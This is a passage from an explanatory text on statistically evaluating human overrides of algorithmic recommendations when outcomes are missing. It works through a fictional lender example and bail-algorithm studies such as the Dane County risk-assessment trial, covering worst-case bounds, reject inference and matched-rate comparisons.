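The share of overrides with observable outcomes can differ greatly from one place to another. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw and overrode 232 recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in 162 of them the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, so the court could see how the defendant behaved. In the other 70, the judge set cash bail against a recommendation to release, so nobody could see how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. For the lender, most of the overrides, 100 out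 of 150, have unobserved outcomes.

Scoring an override also requires knowing what the rejected recommendation would have been worth. This is easy for the lender, because declining an applicant earns nothing. It is harder in bail cases, because a defendant who pays cash bail goes free and may still miss a court date. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by judging every decision against what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. They describe this as a limitation, since the right decision might also depend on what the defendant would do under cash bail, and accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

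When someone overrides a recommended price or treatment, the organisation never learns what the recommendation would have produced. Suppose an algorithm recommends selling a perishable product at $10, and a shop manager charges $12 and sells 40 of the 100 units in stock, for $480. The shop will not find out how many it would have sold at $10. If the 40 buyers would also have bought at the lower price, the recommendation would have earned at least $400, and at most $1,000 if all 100 units had sold. The override was then worth between −$520 and +$80. Similarly, when a doctor changes a recommended drug, the doctor cannot tell from the patient's recovery how the patient would have done on the recommended one.

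### The loan example, case by case

The lender can score the 50 overrides to approve, which gained 25, but not the 100 overrides to decline, which were worth 5*k* − 100. All 150 overrides were worth 5*k* − 75, which is positive only if *k* is above 15.

The lender knows only that *k* lies between 0 and 100. The overrides lost $75,000 if none of the 100 would have defaulted and gained $425,000 if all of them would have. These figures are worst-case bounds, the widest range that the records allow. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) describes the general method, called Manski bounds. The analyst splits a policy's value into the part that the data identify and the part that they do not, then fills in the missing outcomes with the lowest possible value and then the highest.

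The positive side of the range is more than five times as long as the negative side, but this does not make a gain more likely. The upper end assumes that all 100 applicants would have defaulted, although the algorithm approved them all and only 5 percent of the approved applicants who received loans defaulted. The break-even point of 15 defaults in 100 is more informative. On these figures, the reviewer is worth keeping only if the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate at least three times the 5 percent for loans that both reviewer and algorithm approved.

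Worst-case bounds can be even less helpful than this. Angelova and colleagues computed them for their bail judges by assuming first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct and then that every one would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The paper's own estimate of 90 percent also uses the nearly random assignment of judges to defendants.

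The lender could narrow the range by making assumptions about the applicants its reviewers declined. Guerdan and colleagues let analysts set lower and upper limits on the risk of the people screened out, and show that several standard statistical assumptions amount to setting such limits. If the lender assumes that the 100 applicants were at least as risky as the borrowers it accepted, but that no more than 40 percent would have defaulted, then *k* lies between 5 and 40 and the overrides were worth between −50 and +125. The lender still could not tell whether they made or lost money. To do so, it would need to justify a lower limit above 15 percent or an upper limit below 15 percent, and the log contains no evidence for either.

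### Three shortcuts that hide the gap

Many organisations would rather report a single number than a range. Three common methods each give the lender a different number from the same log.

The simplest approach is to score only the overrides with recorded outcomes. The lender would report that 50 overrides earned $25,000, or $500 each, with a default rate of 10 percent against the 20 percent at which a loan breaks even. These figures are correct but leave out two-thirds of the overrides. If *k* is below 15, the overrides as a whole lost money. The lender also can't assume that a reviewer who is good at one kind of override is good at the other, because seeing that a low-scoring applicant has a steady income the data missed is a different skill from spotting a problem with a high-scoring one. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, reports that analysts often judge credit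 scores in a similar way, dropping the rejected applicants and measuring a score's performance only on the approved ones.

A second shortcut gives the overridden applicants the default rate of similar people who received loans. Of the 600 agreed loans, 5 percent defaulted, so the lender would set *k* = 5 and conclude that its overrides lost $50,000. This assumes that the reviewer knew nothing useful beyond the recommendation, so that the 100 declined applicants were no riskier than 100 picked at random from the 700 the algorithm approved. At a 5 percent default rate the average loan earns $750, so the method counts a $750 loss for every override to decline, even if all 100 applicants would have defaulted.

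Angelova and colleagues explain that in bail cases, estimating the algorithm's performance from released defendants alone gives a biased answer unless, among the cases in question, judges' release decisions are unrelated to defendants' risk of misconduct. In the loan example, the default rate among all 700 applicants whom the algorithm would approve is (30 + *k*)/700. If *k* is 20, this is 7.1 percent, so the 5 percent figure is 2.1 points too low. The difference is 15 defaults, or $75,000, which turns a gain of $25,000 into a loss of $50,000.

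Rejected applicants may be worse risks than accepted ones, and some methods of reject inference try to correct for this. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) describes one called parcelling, which sorts applicants into score bands and gives the rejected ones in each band a higher default rate than the accepted ones, by an amount the statistician chooses. For the lender, doubling the 5 percent rate makes the overrides worth −25, tripling it makes them worth nothing, and quadrupling it makes them worth +25, so the statistician's choice determines whether the reviewer looks good or bad. In the paper's tests, models built with parcelling ranked applicants about as well as a model fitted only to people who had received loans. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), when the reasons for rejection are related to default in ways the data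 do not record, the inference relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

Records from other lenders would be better evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* followed the credit reports of rejected and approved applicants, more than 90 percent of whom had at least one loan on file. Rejected applicants had higher default rates across credit products. Most of them were probably not rejected by override, so the result does not give the lender a value for *k*, but the lender could check the credit reports of its own 100 applicants. A default on a car loan or credit card elsewhere is an imperfect guide to what would have happened on the lender's own loan, because the size and interest rate may differ.

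The third shortcut fills in the missing outcomes from the algorithm's own score. If the score gives the 100 declined applicants an average default probability of 4 percent, the lender sets *k* = 4 and values the overrides at −55. The lender is then using the algorithm's predictions to grade the algorithm. If the algorithm approves everyone whose predicted default probability is below the break-even point of 20 percent, the score predicts a profit on every applicant the algorithm approves, so every override to decline must look like a loss. Overrides to approve would all look like losses too if the lender valued them in the same way.

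The lender's records give it a reason to doubt the score in the overridden cases. The algorithm declined the 50 applicants whom the reviewer approved, so it must have given each a default probability of at least 20 percent, which implies at least 10 expected defaults. Only 5 defaulted. The score was therefore too pessimistic about these applicants, and it may have been too optimistic about the 100 whom the reviewer declined.

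Credit analysts call this approach extrapolation, because it uses a model fitted to accepted applicants to predict the outcomes of rejected ones. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), its drawback is that it relies on how well the original model performs on the rejects. The lender cannot check that performance. Khan and colleagues call the assumption behind such a step "strong and unverifiable", and say that it will generally lead to biased estimates unless the model has the right form. Reviewers make the problem worse, because the model learns only from applicants who passed their checks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* makes a similar point about judges, who may see information that the algorithm lacks.

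Recording everything the reviewer sees would help, but might not be enough. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail with selective labels even when people use only recorded information. Suppose reviewers decline every applicant who has changed jobs in the past month. Even if the lender records every job change, it has no repayments from similar borrowers with which to estimate whether the declined applicants would have repaid.

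### Why a larger log does not help

Collecting more applications would not narrow the range for the value of the overrides, which is −$75 to +$425 per application. Suppose the lender had 100,000 applications instead of 1,000, with everything in the same proportions. It would have 5,000 overrides to approve and would know their 10 percent default rate much more precisely. The range would stay as wide because the lender would also have 10,000 overrides to decline, with no repayment record for any of them.

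More data reduces sampling error, which is the chance that the cases in the log happen to be unusual. The lender's main problem is that it has never observed the outcome it needs, and a longer log would still lack that outcome. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) treats the two problems separately. It first covers what an analyst could learn from an infinite number of cases, then turns to samples of a realistic size. Khan and colleagues similarly prove that, as the number of cases grows, their estimated bounds converge to the true lower and upper limits rather than to a single value.

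A larger log can make the shortcuts more misleading. The 5 percent default rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points with 600 agreed loans, and about 0.09 with 60,000. An analyst who applied that rate to the overridden applicants would report a loss of $50 per application with a very narrow margin of error, whether the true *k* per hundred was 5 or 50. That margin reflects only uncertainty about the default rate among people who received loans, not the assumption that the declined applicants would have defaulted at the same rate.

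The width of the range depends on how often reviewers decline against the recommendation. Each such override could be worth anything from −1 to +4, so each adds 5 to the width, and 100 of them make it 500. If reviewers had declined only 10 applicants against the recommendation, the width would be 50. Ben-Michael and colleagues find the same pattern in bail, where the bounds tend to be narrow when the judge's decisions match the recommendations. They use a randomized trial to make the bounds as tight as the data allow. But a lender should not discourage overrides just to make them easier to measure, since it might prevent valuable ones.

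The lender can narrow the range without that drawback by learning what happens to some of the applicants its reviewers want to decline. It could block a small random share of overrides and make those loans. If it assigns applications to reviewers at random, it may already have some evidence, because reviewers differ in how strict they are. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a recorded outcome under another.

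## Three comparisons from one randomized trial of bail recommendations

The Dane County bail trial had only two groups of hearings, one in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation and one in which the judge did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues use them to compare all three policies. They derive an exact formula for comparing the judge with and without the recommendation, but only bounds for the two comparisons that involve the algorithm alone.

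### How the trial worked

Shortly after an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer decides whether the person can leave jail on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. The county calls this officer a commissioner, but most of the researchers say "judge". The county looked into using a risk assessment at these hearings partly because of concern about racial disparities, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. The county chose the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation.

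The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these with other information, including the county's policies and resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Below, "the tool" means the scores and the formula together.

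*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomized the hearings. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the tool's recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer a case into one group, because only the clerk knew which number was coming next. Staff worked out the recommendation for every case, so researchers know what the tool recommended even where the judge did not see it.

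In both groups the judge had information that the tool lacked. A police officer's sworn statement described the arrest, a defence lawyer sometimes mentioned the person's job, family or years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details. The researchers had no record of this information.

The county randomized hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Their September 2025 article reports on one outcome, arrest for a new crime. The October 2024 preprint also covers missed court dates and new violent crime.

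### Two tables of agreement

The first table covers the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

The next covers the 948 hearings in which the judge saw it.

| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
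|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The difference between the two rates of disagreement, 30.1 and 24.5 percent, has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, so it is probably not due to chance.

The recommendation changed who got cash bail more than it changed how many people got it. The judge set cash bail in 25.2 percent of hearings without the recommendation and 25.6 percent with it. The tool was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36 percent of cases in each group.

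### Why the difference in errors is exact

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge whether a bail decision is correct by what the arrestee would do on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The court can count only the false negatives, so the judge's total error rate is unknown in both groups.

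The difference between the two error rates can still be estimated without knowing either, and the lender can make the same calculation. Suppose that *G* of every thousand applicants would repay a loan. With the algorithm, the reviewers approved 615 people who repaid and 35 who defaulted. Without it, they approved 580 who repaid and 60 who defaulted. They therefore wrongly declined *G* − 615 people with the algorithm and *G* − 580 without it. The lender doesn't know *G*, but the first number is 35 smaller whatever *G* is. The reviewers also approved 25 fewer defaulters with the algorithm, so they made 60 fewer errors in total. If each good applicant turned away costs 1 and each default costs 4, the saving is 35 + 100 = 135, which is the value of the tool found earlier.

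This works because the lender chose the second thousand at random, which makes *G* the same in both groups, apart from chance. In the bail trial, *G* corresponds to the share of arrestees who would not offend on a signature bond. The judge gave some of them a signature bond (true negatives) and set cash bail for the rest (false positives). Written as shares of all hearings,

false positives + true negatives = the share who would not offend on a signature bond.

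The right-hand side is the same in both groups, so every extra point of true negatives in one group means one point fewer of false positives. The difference in total error is then

errors with the recommendation − errors without it = (change in false negatives) − (change in true negatives).

Both terms on the right count people who received signature bonds, and the court knows how those people behaved. (The published article has a sign the wrong way round in the step before this result, but its theorem is correct.)

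Imai and colleagues report the counts needed to apply the formula to arrests for new crimes. They used a slightly earlier version of the data, in which 27.7 percent of arrestees were arrested again, compared with 25 percent in the later version.

| Judge's decision and what followed | Recommendation seen (948) | Not seen (943) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 202 (21.31%) | 211 (22.38%) | −1.07 |
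| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negative) | 503 (53.06%) | 494 (52.39%) | +0.67 |

The change in error is −1.07 − 0.67, or 1.74 points fewer errors when the judge saw the recommendation. With groups of this size, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.0 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. The same calculation gives 0.8 points more errors for missed court dates and 2.0 points more for violent crime, neither distinguishable from zero.

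Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for the arrestees' recorded characteristics and find no statistically significant effect of the recommendation on false negatives, false positives or total errors. They then look separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and test whether seeing the recommendation made the judge's overrides more accurate. They find no significant evidence that it did. They call the estimates relatively precise, but an interval like the one above is consistent with a gain or loss of several points.

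### Why the tool alone gets only a range

The tool never decided a case by itself in this trial. Cases where the judge and the tool agreed cancel out, so the comparison between the judge with the recommendation and the tool alone depends on the 232 overrides.

If *r* of the 162 people released against the recommendation offended, the judge was wrong in *r* cases and the tool would have been wrong in the other 162 − *r*.

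If *u* of the 70 people given cash bail against the recommendation would have offended on a signature bond, the tool would have been wrong in *u* cases and the judge was wrong in 70 − *u*. Nobody knows *u*. Subtracting the judge's errors from the tool's gives

(162 − 2*r*) + (2*u* − 70) = 92 − 2*r* + 2*u*.

Each of the 70 people adds one error to either the tool's count or the judge's. The difference between the two counts can therefore vary by up to 140 errors, or 14.8 percent of the 948 hearings, which is twice the 7.4 percent of hearings with this kind of override. Similarly, the lender's count of correct decisions had a range of 200 because its reviewers declined 100 applicants against the recommendation.

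The hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation can narrow this range. Suppose the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one, and the person offended in 12 percent of hearings where the judge saw the recommendation and 13 percent of hearings where the judge did not. Because of randomization, the share of people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond and who would offend on one is the same in both groups, so it must be at least 13 percent. In the group where the judge saw the recommendation, at least one point of that share must therefore be among the 7.4 percent who got cash bail against the tool's recommendation. This narrows the range by two points. Making the same comparison within sets of arrestees with similar records can narrow it further.

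Borrowing information in this way also narrows the range for the comparison between the tool alone and the judge alone. The group in which the judge did not see the recommendation would by itself give a range of nearly 19 points, because the judge set cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 9.4 percent of those hearings. Using both groups gives a range no wider than in the other comparison.

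### What the trial found about the tool alone

A rough estimate of *r* shows which conclusions the overrides can support. Of the 705 people who got a signature bond after the judge saw the recommendation, 202 (29 percent) had a new arrest. If the 162 people released against the recommendation had the same rate, *r* would be about 46.

| Tool's errors minus judge's | Formula | If *r* = 46 | Share of hearings |
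|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 92 − *r* + *u* | 46 to 116 | 4.9 to 12.2 points |
| False negatives | *u* − *r* | −46 to 24 | −4.9 to 2.5 points |
| All errors | 92 − 2*r* + 2*u* | 0 to 140 | 0 to 14.8 points |

*The range in each row comes from letting* u *run from 0 to 70. Sampling error is not included.*

On these figures, the tool has more false positives than the judge whatever the value of *u*, but the sign of the difference in false negatives is unknown. The result for all errors is borderline. If the tool predicts risk better than chance, the people it recommended for cash bail were riskier than average, so *r* was above 46 and the range for all errors includes some negative values.

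Ben-Michael and colleagues' own estimates show the same pattern. The tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. Differences in false negatives were generally not statistically significant. For new crimes, the tool would have made significantly more total errors among non-white arrestees, but not clearly more in the full sample. Angelova and colleagues found a very different result for bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city, and the choice of cutoff may explain part of the difference.

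For new violent crime, the preprint reports that the tool made significantly more errors overall. Only 44 people who got signature bonds after the judge saw the recommendation were later arrested for violence. Even if all 44 had been among the 162 released against the recommendation, the tool would still have made at least 92 − 88 = 4 more errors than the judge. When an offence is rare, almost everyone given cash bail is a false positive, so the policy that sets cash bail more often will usually make more errors.

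This method works for any rule whose decision analysts can compute for every case, including one that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, an open-source language model. They instructed it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each arrestee, and asked it to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and then explain its choice. Its decisions would have led to substantially more false positives than the judge's in every subgroup they examined. As with the PSA, differences in false negatives were generally not significant. They tested only one model with one prompt, and the model had none of the police statements or courtroom information available to the judge, so the result is weak evidence about how newer models would do with fuller files.

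The researchers also looked for types of cases in which the recommendation would help. Their estimated rule shows it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime are both relatively high and the violence flag is on. That rule would lower the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

### Varying the cost of the two errors

All the error totals above count a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, but many people would not. Some think jailing a person who would have caused no trouble is the worse mistake, while others worry more about a crime committed on release.

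Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let the cost of a false positive be *ℓ*. The lender's *ℓ* is 0.25, because turning away a good applicant costs a quarter as much as a default. With this cost included, the tool's total minus the judge's becomes

92*ℓ* + (1 + *ℓ*)(*u* − *r*).

The smallest possible value comes at *u* = 0. If *ℓ* is greater than *r*/(92 − *r*), even that value is above zero, and the tool would be worse whatever the missing outcomes were. This threshold is 1 at *r* = 46 and almost 1.9 at *r* = 60.

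Ben-Michael and colleagues run the test for values of *ℓ* from 0.01 to 100. At each value, the human is preferable if the lower bound is significantly above zero, and the tool is preferable if the upper bound is significantly below zero. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

For new crimes, the judge deciding alone is preferable to the tool alone when *ℓ* is 1.78 or more. In the preprint, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The results for white and female arrestees are ambiguous for new crimes and missed court dates. The tool alone is not preferable at any value of *ℓ* in the range.

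The researchers summarise this by saying that human decisions are preferable when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative, or worse. That is generous for new crimes, where the threshold is 1.78 and the comparison is therefore inconclusive for someone who thinks the two errors equally bad. The preprint's introduction also claims that the tool made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 1.63. The analysis never found the tool better, but at low values of *ℓ* the data are compatible with either the tool or the judge being better.

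### The final results, and some limits

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their findings as an illustration of the method, because they used interim data. Griffin and colleagues summarise the results of the full trial, which followed each case for two years. As in the interim data, commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the recommendation, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

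These changes had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the recommendation and 27 percent without it. There was also no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues compare rates of crime and missed hearings, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compare errors in judgement. If cash bail does nothing to prevent crime, a tool that helped judges identify the riskiest people would lower the error rate without changing the crime rate. In Dane County neither measure improved. The summary includes no comparison of the tool alone with the commissioners, so the evidence on that question still comes from the interim data.

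Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses about why there was no effect. One is that the tool did not classify risk well in the county, because people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people scored as low risk. The other is that bail did little to change behaviour.

The county ended the comparison with commissioners deciding alone before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that, starting January 3, 2020, staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

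The trial took place in one county and may have involved only a few judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that "the same human judge" decided in both groups, but they do not report how many judges took part. A few judges who were already good at spotting low-risk defendants, or who were set in their ways, could have produced these results, which might then not hold elsewhere.

According to Griffin and colleagues, prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the recommendation. This casts some doubt on the assumption that it affected arrestees only through the judge's decision. A defence lawyer could have told a client about it, although none of the researchers report that this happened.

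### Judging a decision by both outcomes

The definition of a correct decision may matter more than any of these limits. Imai and colleagues base theirs on both potential outcomes instead of the signature-bond outcome alone, and this divides arrestees into three groups.

| Group | On a signature bond | With cash bail | Is cash bail correct, judged by the signature-bond outcome alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
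| Safe | No offence | No offence | No |
| Preventable | Offence | No offence | Yes |
| Risky | Offence | Offence | Yes |

The two definitions disagree about the risky group, who offend with or without cash bail. Setting cash bail for them is correct if only the signature-bond outcome counts. When both outcomes are considered, the bail achieves nothing, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the court wants from it.

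The risky group seems to be large in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not with cash bail. Since about 27 percent of cases led to new criminal activity, cash bail would probably have prevented fewer than one in five of these offences.

Counting useless bail as an error could change the comparison with the tool a great deal. Suppose that one in five of the would-be offenders in the overridden cases was preventable, and that *r* is still 46. The tool then makes 92 + 0.4(*u* − 46) more errors than the judge, which is about 74 to 102, a much narrower range than the earlier 0 to 140. Under these assumptions the tool is clearly worse, because it recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it. This is only a sketch, since nobody knows whether the one-in-five figure holds in the overridden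 cases.

Using both outcomes requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so no record shows who belongs to which group. Using three groups already assumes that there is no fourth group of people who would offend only if the judge set cash bail. That assumption could be wrong, because someone who cannot pay might lose a job while in jail and then turn to crime.

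Analysts also need to know how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, and the reverse. Imai and colleagues estimate this by assuming that, among arrestees who look alike in the data, the judge's decision was unrelated to how each would behave. The share of preventable people among similar arrestees would then be the offence rate of those with signature bonds minus the rate of those with cash bail. The lender who gives declined applicants the default rate of similar borrowers makes the same assumption. In a courtroom, the assumption could easily be false because the judge has read the police statement and heard from the lawyers. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and test how their results change when the assumption fails to varying degrees. Ben-Michael and colleagues do not need it, since their method relies on the random assignment of the recommendation and allows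 the judge to use any information.

Imai and colleagues applied the both-outcomes approach to preliminary data from the same trial and found that seeing the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They found some suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men in the riskier groups, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They also concluded that the tool's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless the harm of a new crime is sufficiently great.

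## Setting the algorithm's cutoff and the cost of each error

In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it, which largely explains why it had more false positives. The county could have removed this extra strictness by changing the formula that turns risk scores into recommendations, without changing the scores.

Other organisations can adjust their scoring systems in the same way, so "the algorithm alone" is a different policy at each cutoff. An as-deployed comparison compares people's decisions with the algorithm's at the cutoff in use. A matched-rate comparison uses the cutoff at which the algorithm would approve, or release, the same share of cases as people do.

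### A loose cutoff in the loan example

Suppose *k* is 20, meaning that 20 of the 100 applicants the reviewer declined against the algorithm's recommendation would have defaulted. At its current cutoff, the algorithm alone would earn $450,000 a month. The reviewed system earns $475,000, so the overrides appear to add $25,000 a month.

Suppose also that, of the 50 lowest-scored applicants the algorithm approves, 20 would default. Lending to all 50 would earn 30 on the repaid loans and lose 80 on the defaults, so the lender would be 50 better off refusing them. If the lender raised the cutoff just enough to refuse them, the algorithm would approve 650 applicants, as many as the reviewer does, and earn 500.

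| Policy | Approved | Defaults | Repaid | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, current cutoff | 700 | 50 | 650 | 450 |
| Reviewer sees the recommendation | 650 | 35 | 615 | 475 |
| Algorithm alone, stricter cutoff | 650 | 30 | 620 | 500 |

*Thousands of dollars a month, at* k *= 20. All figures are fictional.*

The overrides were making up for a loose cutoff. The lender may have chosen it when defaults cost less, or the score may now underestimate the risk of applicants near the cutoff. A reviewer who turns away weak applicants prevents some of the losses, but the lender could have prevented more by tightening the cutoff.

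The right comparison depends on the decision. The as-deployed comparison shows that the lender would lose $25,000 a month if it dismissed its reviewer and left the cutoff alone. The matched-rate comparison shows whether the reviewer ranks applicants better than the score does, and here the reviewer does $25,000 worse than the score. The matched rate is also the realistic alternative for an organisation that cannot change its number of approvals, such as a lender with money for exactly 650 loans.

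A lender that plans to dismiss the reviewer and reset the cutoff at the same time needs to compare the reviewer with the algorithm at the new cutoff. It has no reason to keep the reviewer's 650 approvals. If 12 of the next 50 applicants up the ranking would default, refusing them too would raise the algorithm's payoff from 500 to 510. If only 8 would default, refusing them would lower it to 490. Since the lender can always choose the reviewer's approval rate, the algorithm would earn at least 500 at its best cutoff.

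The lender could also keep the reviewer and tighten the cutoff. It cannot assume that the reviewer would still earn 475, because the new cutoff would change the recommendations, and people respond to recommendations. The reviewer might follow the stricter recommendations and decline applicants who would have repaid, or might approve some applicants they had refused when the algorithm recommended approving them.

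### What matching the rates does

A reviewer can disagree with an algorithm about how many applicants to approve or about which ones. Matching the approval rates removes the disagreement about how many. Suppose the reviewer declined 30 of the 50 lowest-scored applicants and approved the other 20. At the stricter cutoff, the algorithm would decline all 50, so they would now agree about the 30 and disagree about the 20.

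At the stricter cutoff there would be 70 applicants whom only the algorithm would approve and 70 whom only the reviewer approved. The two numbers must be equal when both approve 650, so every applicant whom the reviewer adds takes the place of one whom the algorithm would have chosen. (These are disagreements and not overrides, because the reviewer never saw a recommendation made at the stricter cutoff.)

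When the reviewer and the algorithm approve the same number of loans, the comparison depends only on how many of those loans default. Let *c* be the lender's loss from a default, in thousands of dollars, when a repaid loan earns 1. Each extra default replaces a repaid loan, so it costs the lender 1 + *c*. The reviewer had 35 defaults and the algorithm would have had 30, so at the lender's *c* of 4, the reviewer's approvals earn 5 × 5 = 25 less, or $25,000. Changing *c* would change the size of that gap but could not put the reviewer ahead.

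The lender's log still has no repayment records for the 30 lowest-scored applicants whom the reviewer declined, so the figure of 20 defaults among the 50 is an assumption. Outcomes are also missing in bail decisions, where researchers have found a way around the problem.

### Judges against an algorithm with the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail judges is the fullest matched-rate comparison of people who could override an algorithm. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new crime. About 16 percent of defendants received a 6 for new crime, which led to a recommendation to detain.

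Judges often overrode the algorithm, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, the researchers wanted to know whether these judges disagreed with the algorithm about how much risk was acceptable or about how risky particular defendants were.

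They measured this separately for each judge as

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who then miss a court date or are arrested for a new crime before their case ends. Consider a judge who releases only 75 percent of defendants, when the algorithm would release about 84 percent, but who detains people in exactly the algorithm's order of risk. She overrides many recommendations, yet her Δ is zero, because an algorithm with a stricter cutoff would release the same people. Δ is positive if the people she releases turn out worse than the ones the algorithm would have released in the same number. The figure for the whole system is the average Δ, weighted by each judge's number of cases.

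### How judge assignment fills in the missing outcomes

Court records contain *M*(judge) but not *M*(algorithm), because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate *M*(algorithm) using the way the city assigns cases to judges. The court sits day and night, and judges cover its shifts in rotation, so the time of an arrest largely determines who hears the case. Among people arrested at about the same time, assignment is close to random, so different judges' defendants are similar on average, even in ways that nobody records.

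An algorithm with a given cutoff would release every defendant who scores at or below it, so its misconduct rate would be the average for that whole group. If one judge released all of their defendants in the group, we could observe that average. The same average would apply to the other judges' defendants, because defendants are assigned to judges nearly at random.

Where no judge releases the entire group, the researchers extrapolate by plotting each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fitting a straight line through the points and reading off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. This gives an average misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for the full population and 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeat the step for cutoffs that correspond to release rates from just under 70 percent up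 to 100 percent, and join the results into a curve. The curve's value at a judge's own release rate is the *M*(algorithm) for that judge.

The lender could estimate *k* in the same way if it assigned applications to several reviewers at random. Together they approved 600 of the 700 applicants whom the algorithm recommended, or 86 percent, and 5 percent of those loans defaulted. If the most lenient reviewers approved 95 percent and 6.4 percent of their loans defaulted, a straight line through those two points gives a default rate of just over 7 percent at full approval, or about 50 defaults among the 700. The 600 approved loans account for 30 of them, so *k* is about 20.

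An error of one percentage point in that last step would move *k* by 7, enough to take it from 20 to below the break-even point of 15. The standard errors of the two bail averages above are 1.0 and 0.8 points, even with nearly 38,000 cases. The method replaces a range of 0 to 100 with an estimate, but a lender of ordinary size might still be unable to tell whether its overrides make money.

The straight line is also an assumption, since the average it gives must be right for people whom even lenient judges detain. To check how much their results depend on it, Angelova and colleagues ran one variant that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90 percent in the main analysis. When they didn't use judge assignment at all, the bounds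 on that share ran from 0 to 98 percent. Most of the precision therefore comes from comparing judges of differing leniency, and much less from extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge.

### What the judges' discretion did

Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, at their own release rates. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent had a higher misconduct rate than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

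The 2.4-point and 70 percent figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published the journal version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract repeats the 90 and 10 percent figures and the statement that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The comparison with chance is the less certain of the two. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than a random release rule could be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The 90 percent estimate has a standard error of 6 points. It also depends on a statistical correction for noise in individual judges' results, without which the share is substantially lower. The main correction assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, but a different correction without that assumption gives 92 percent.

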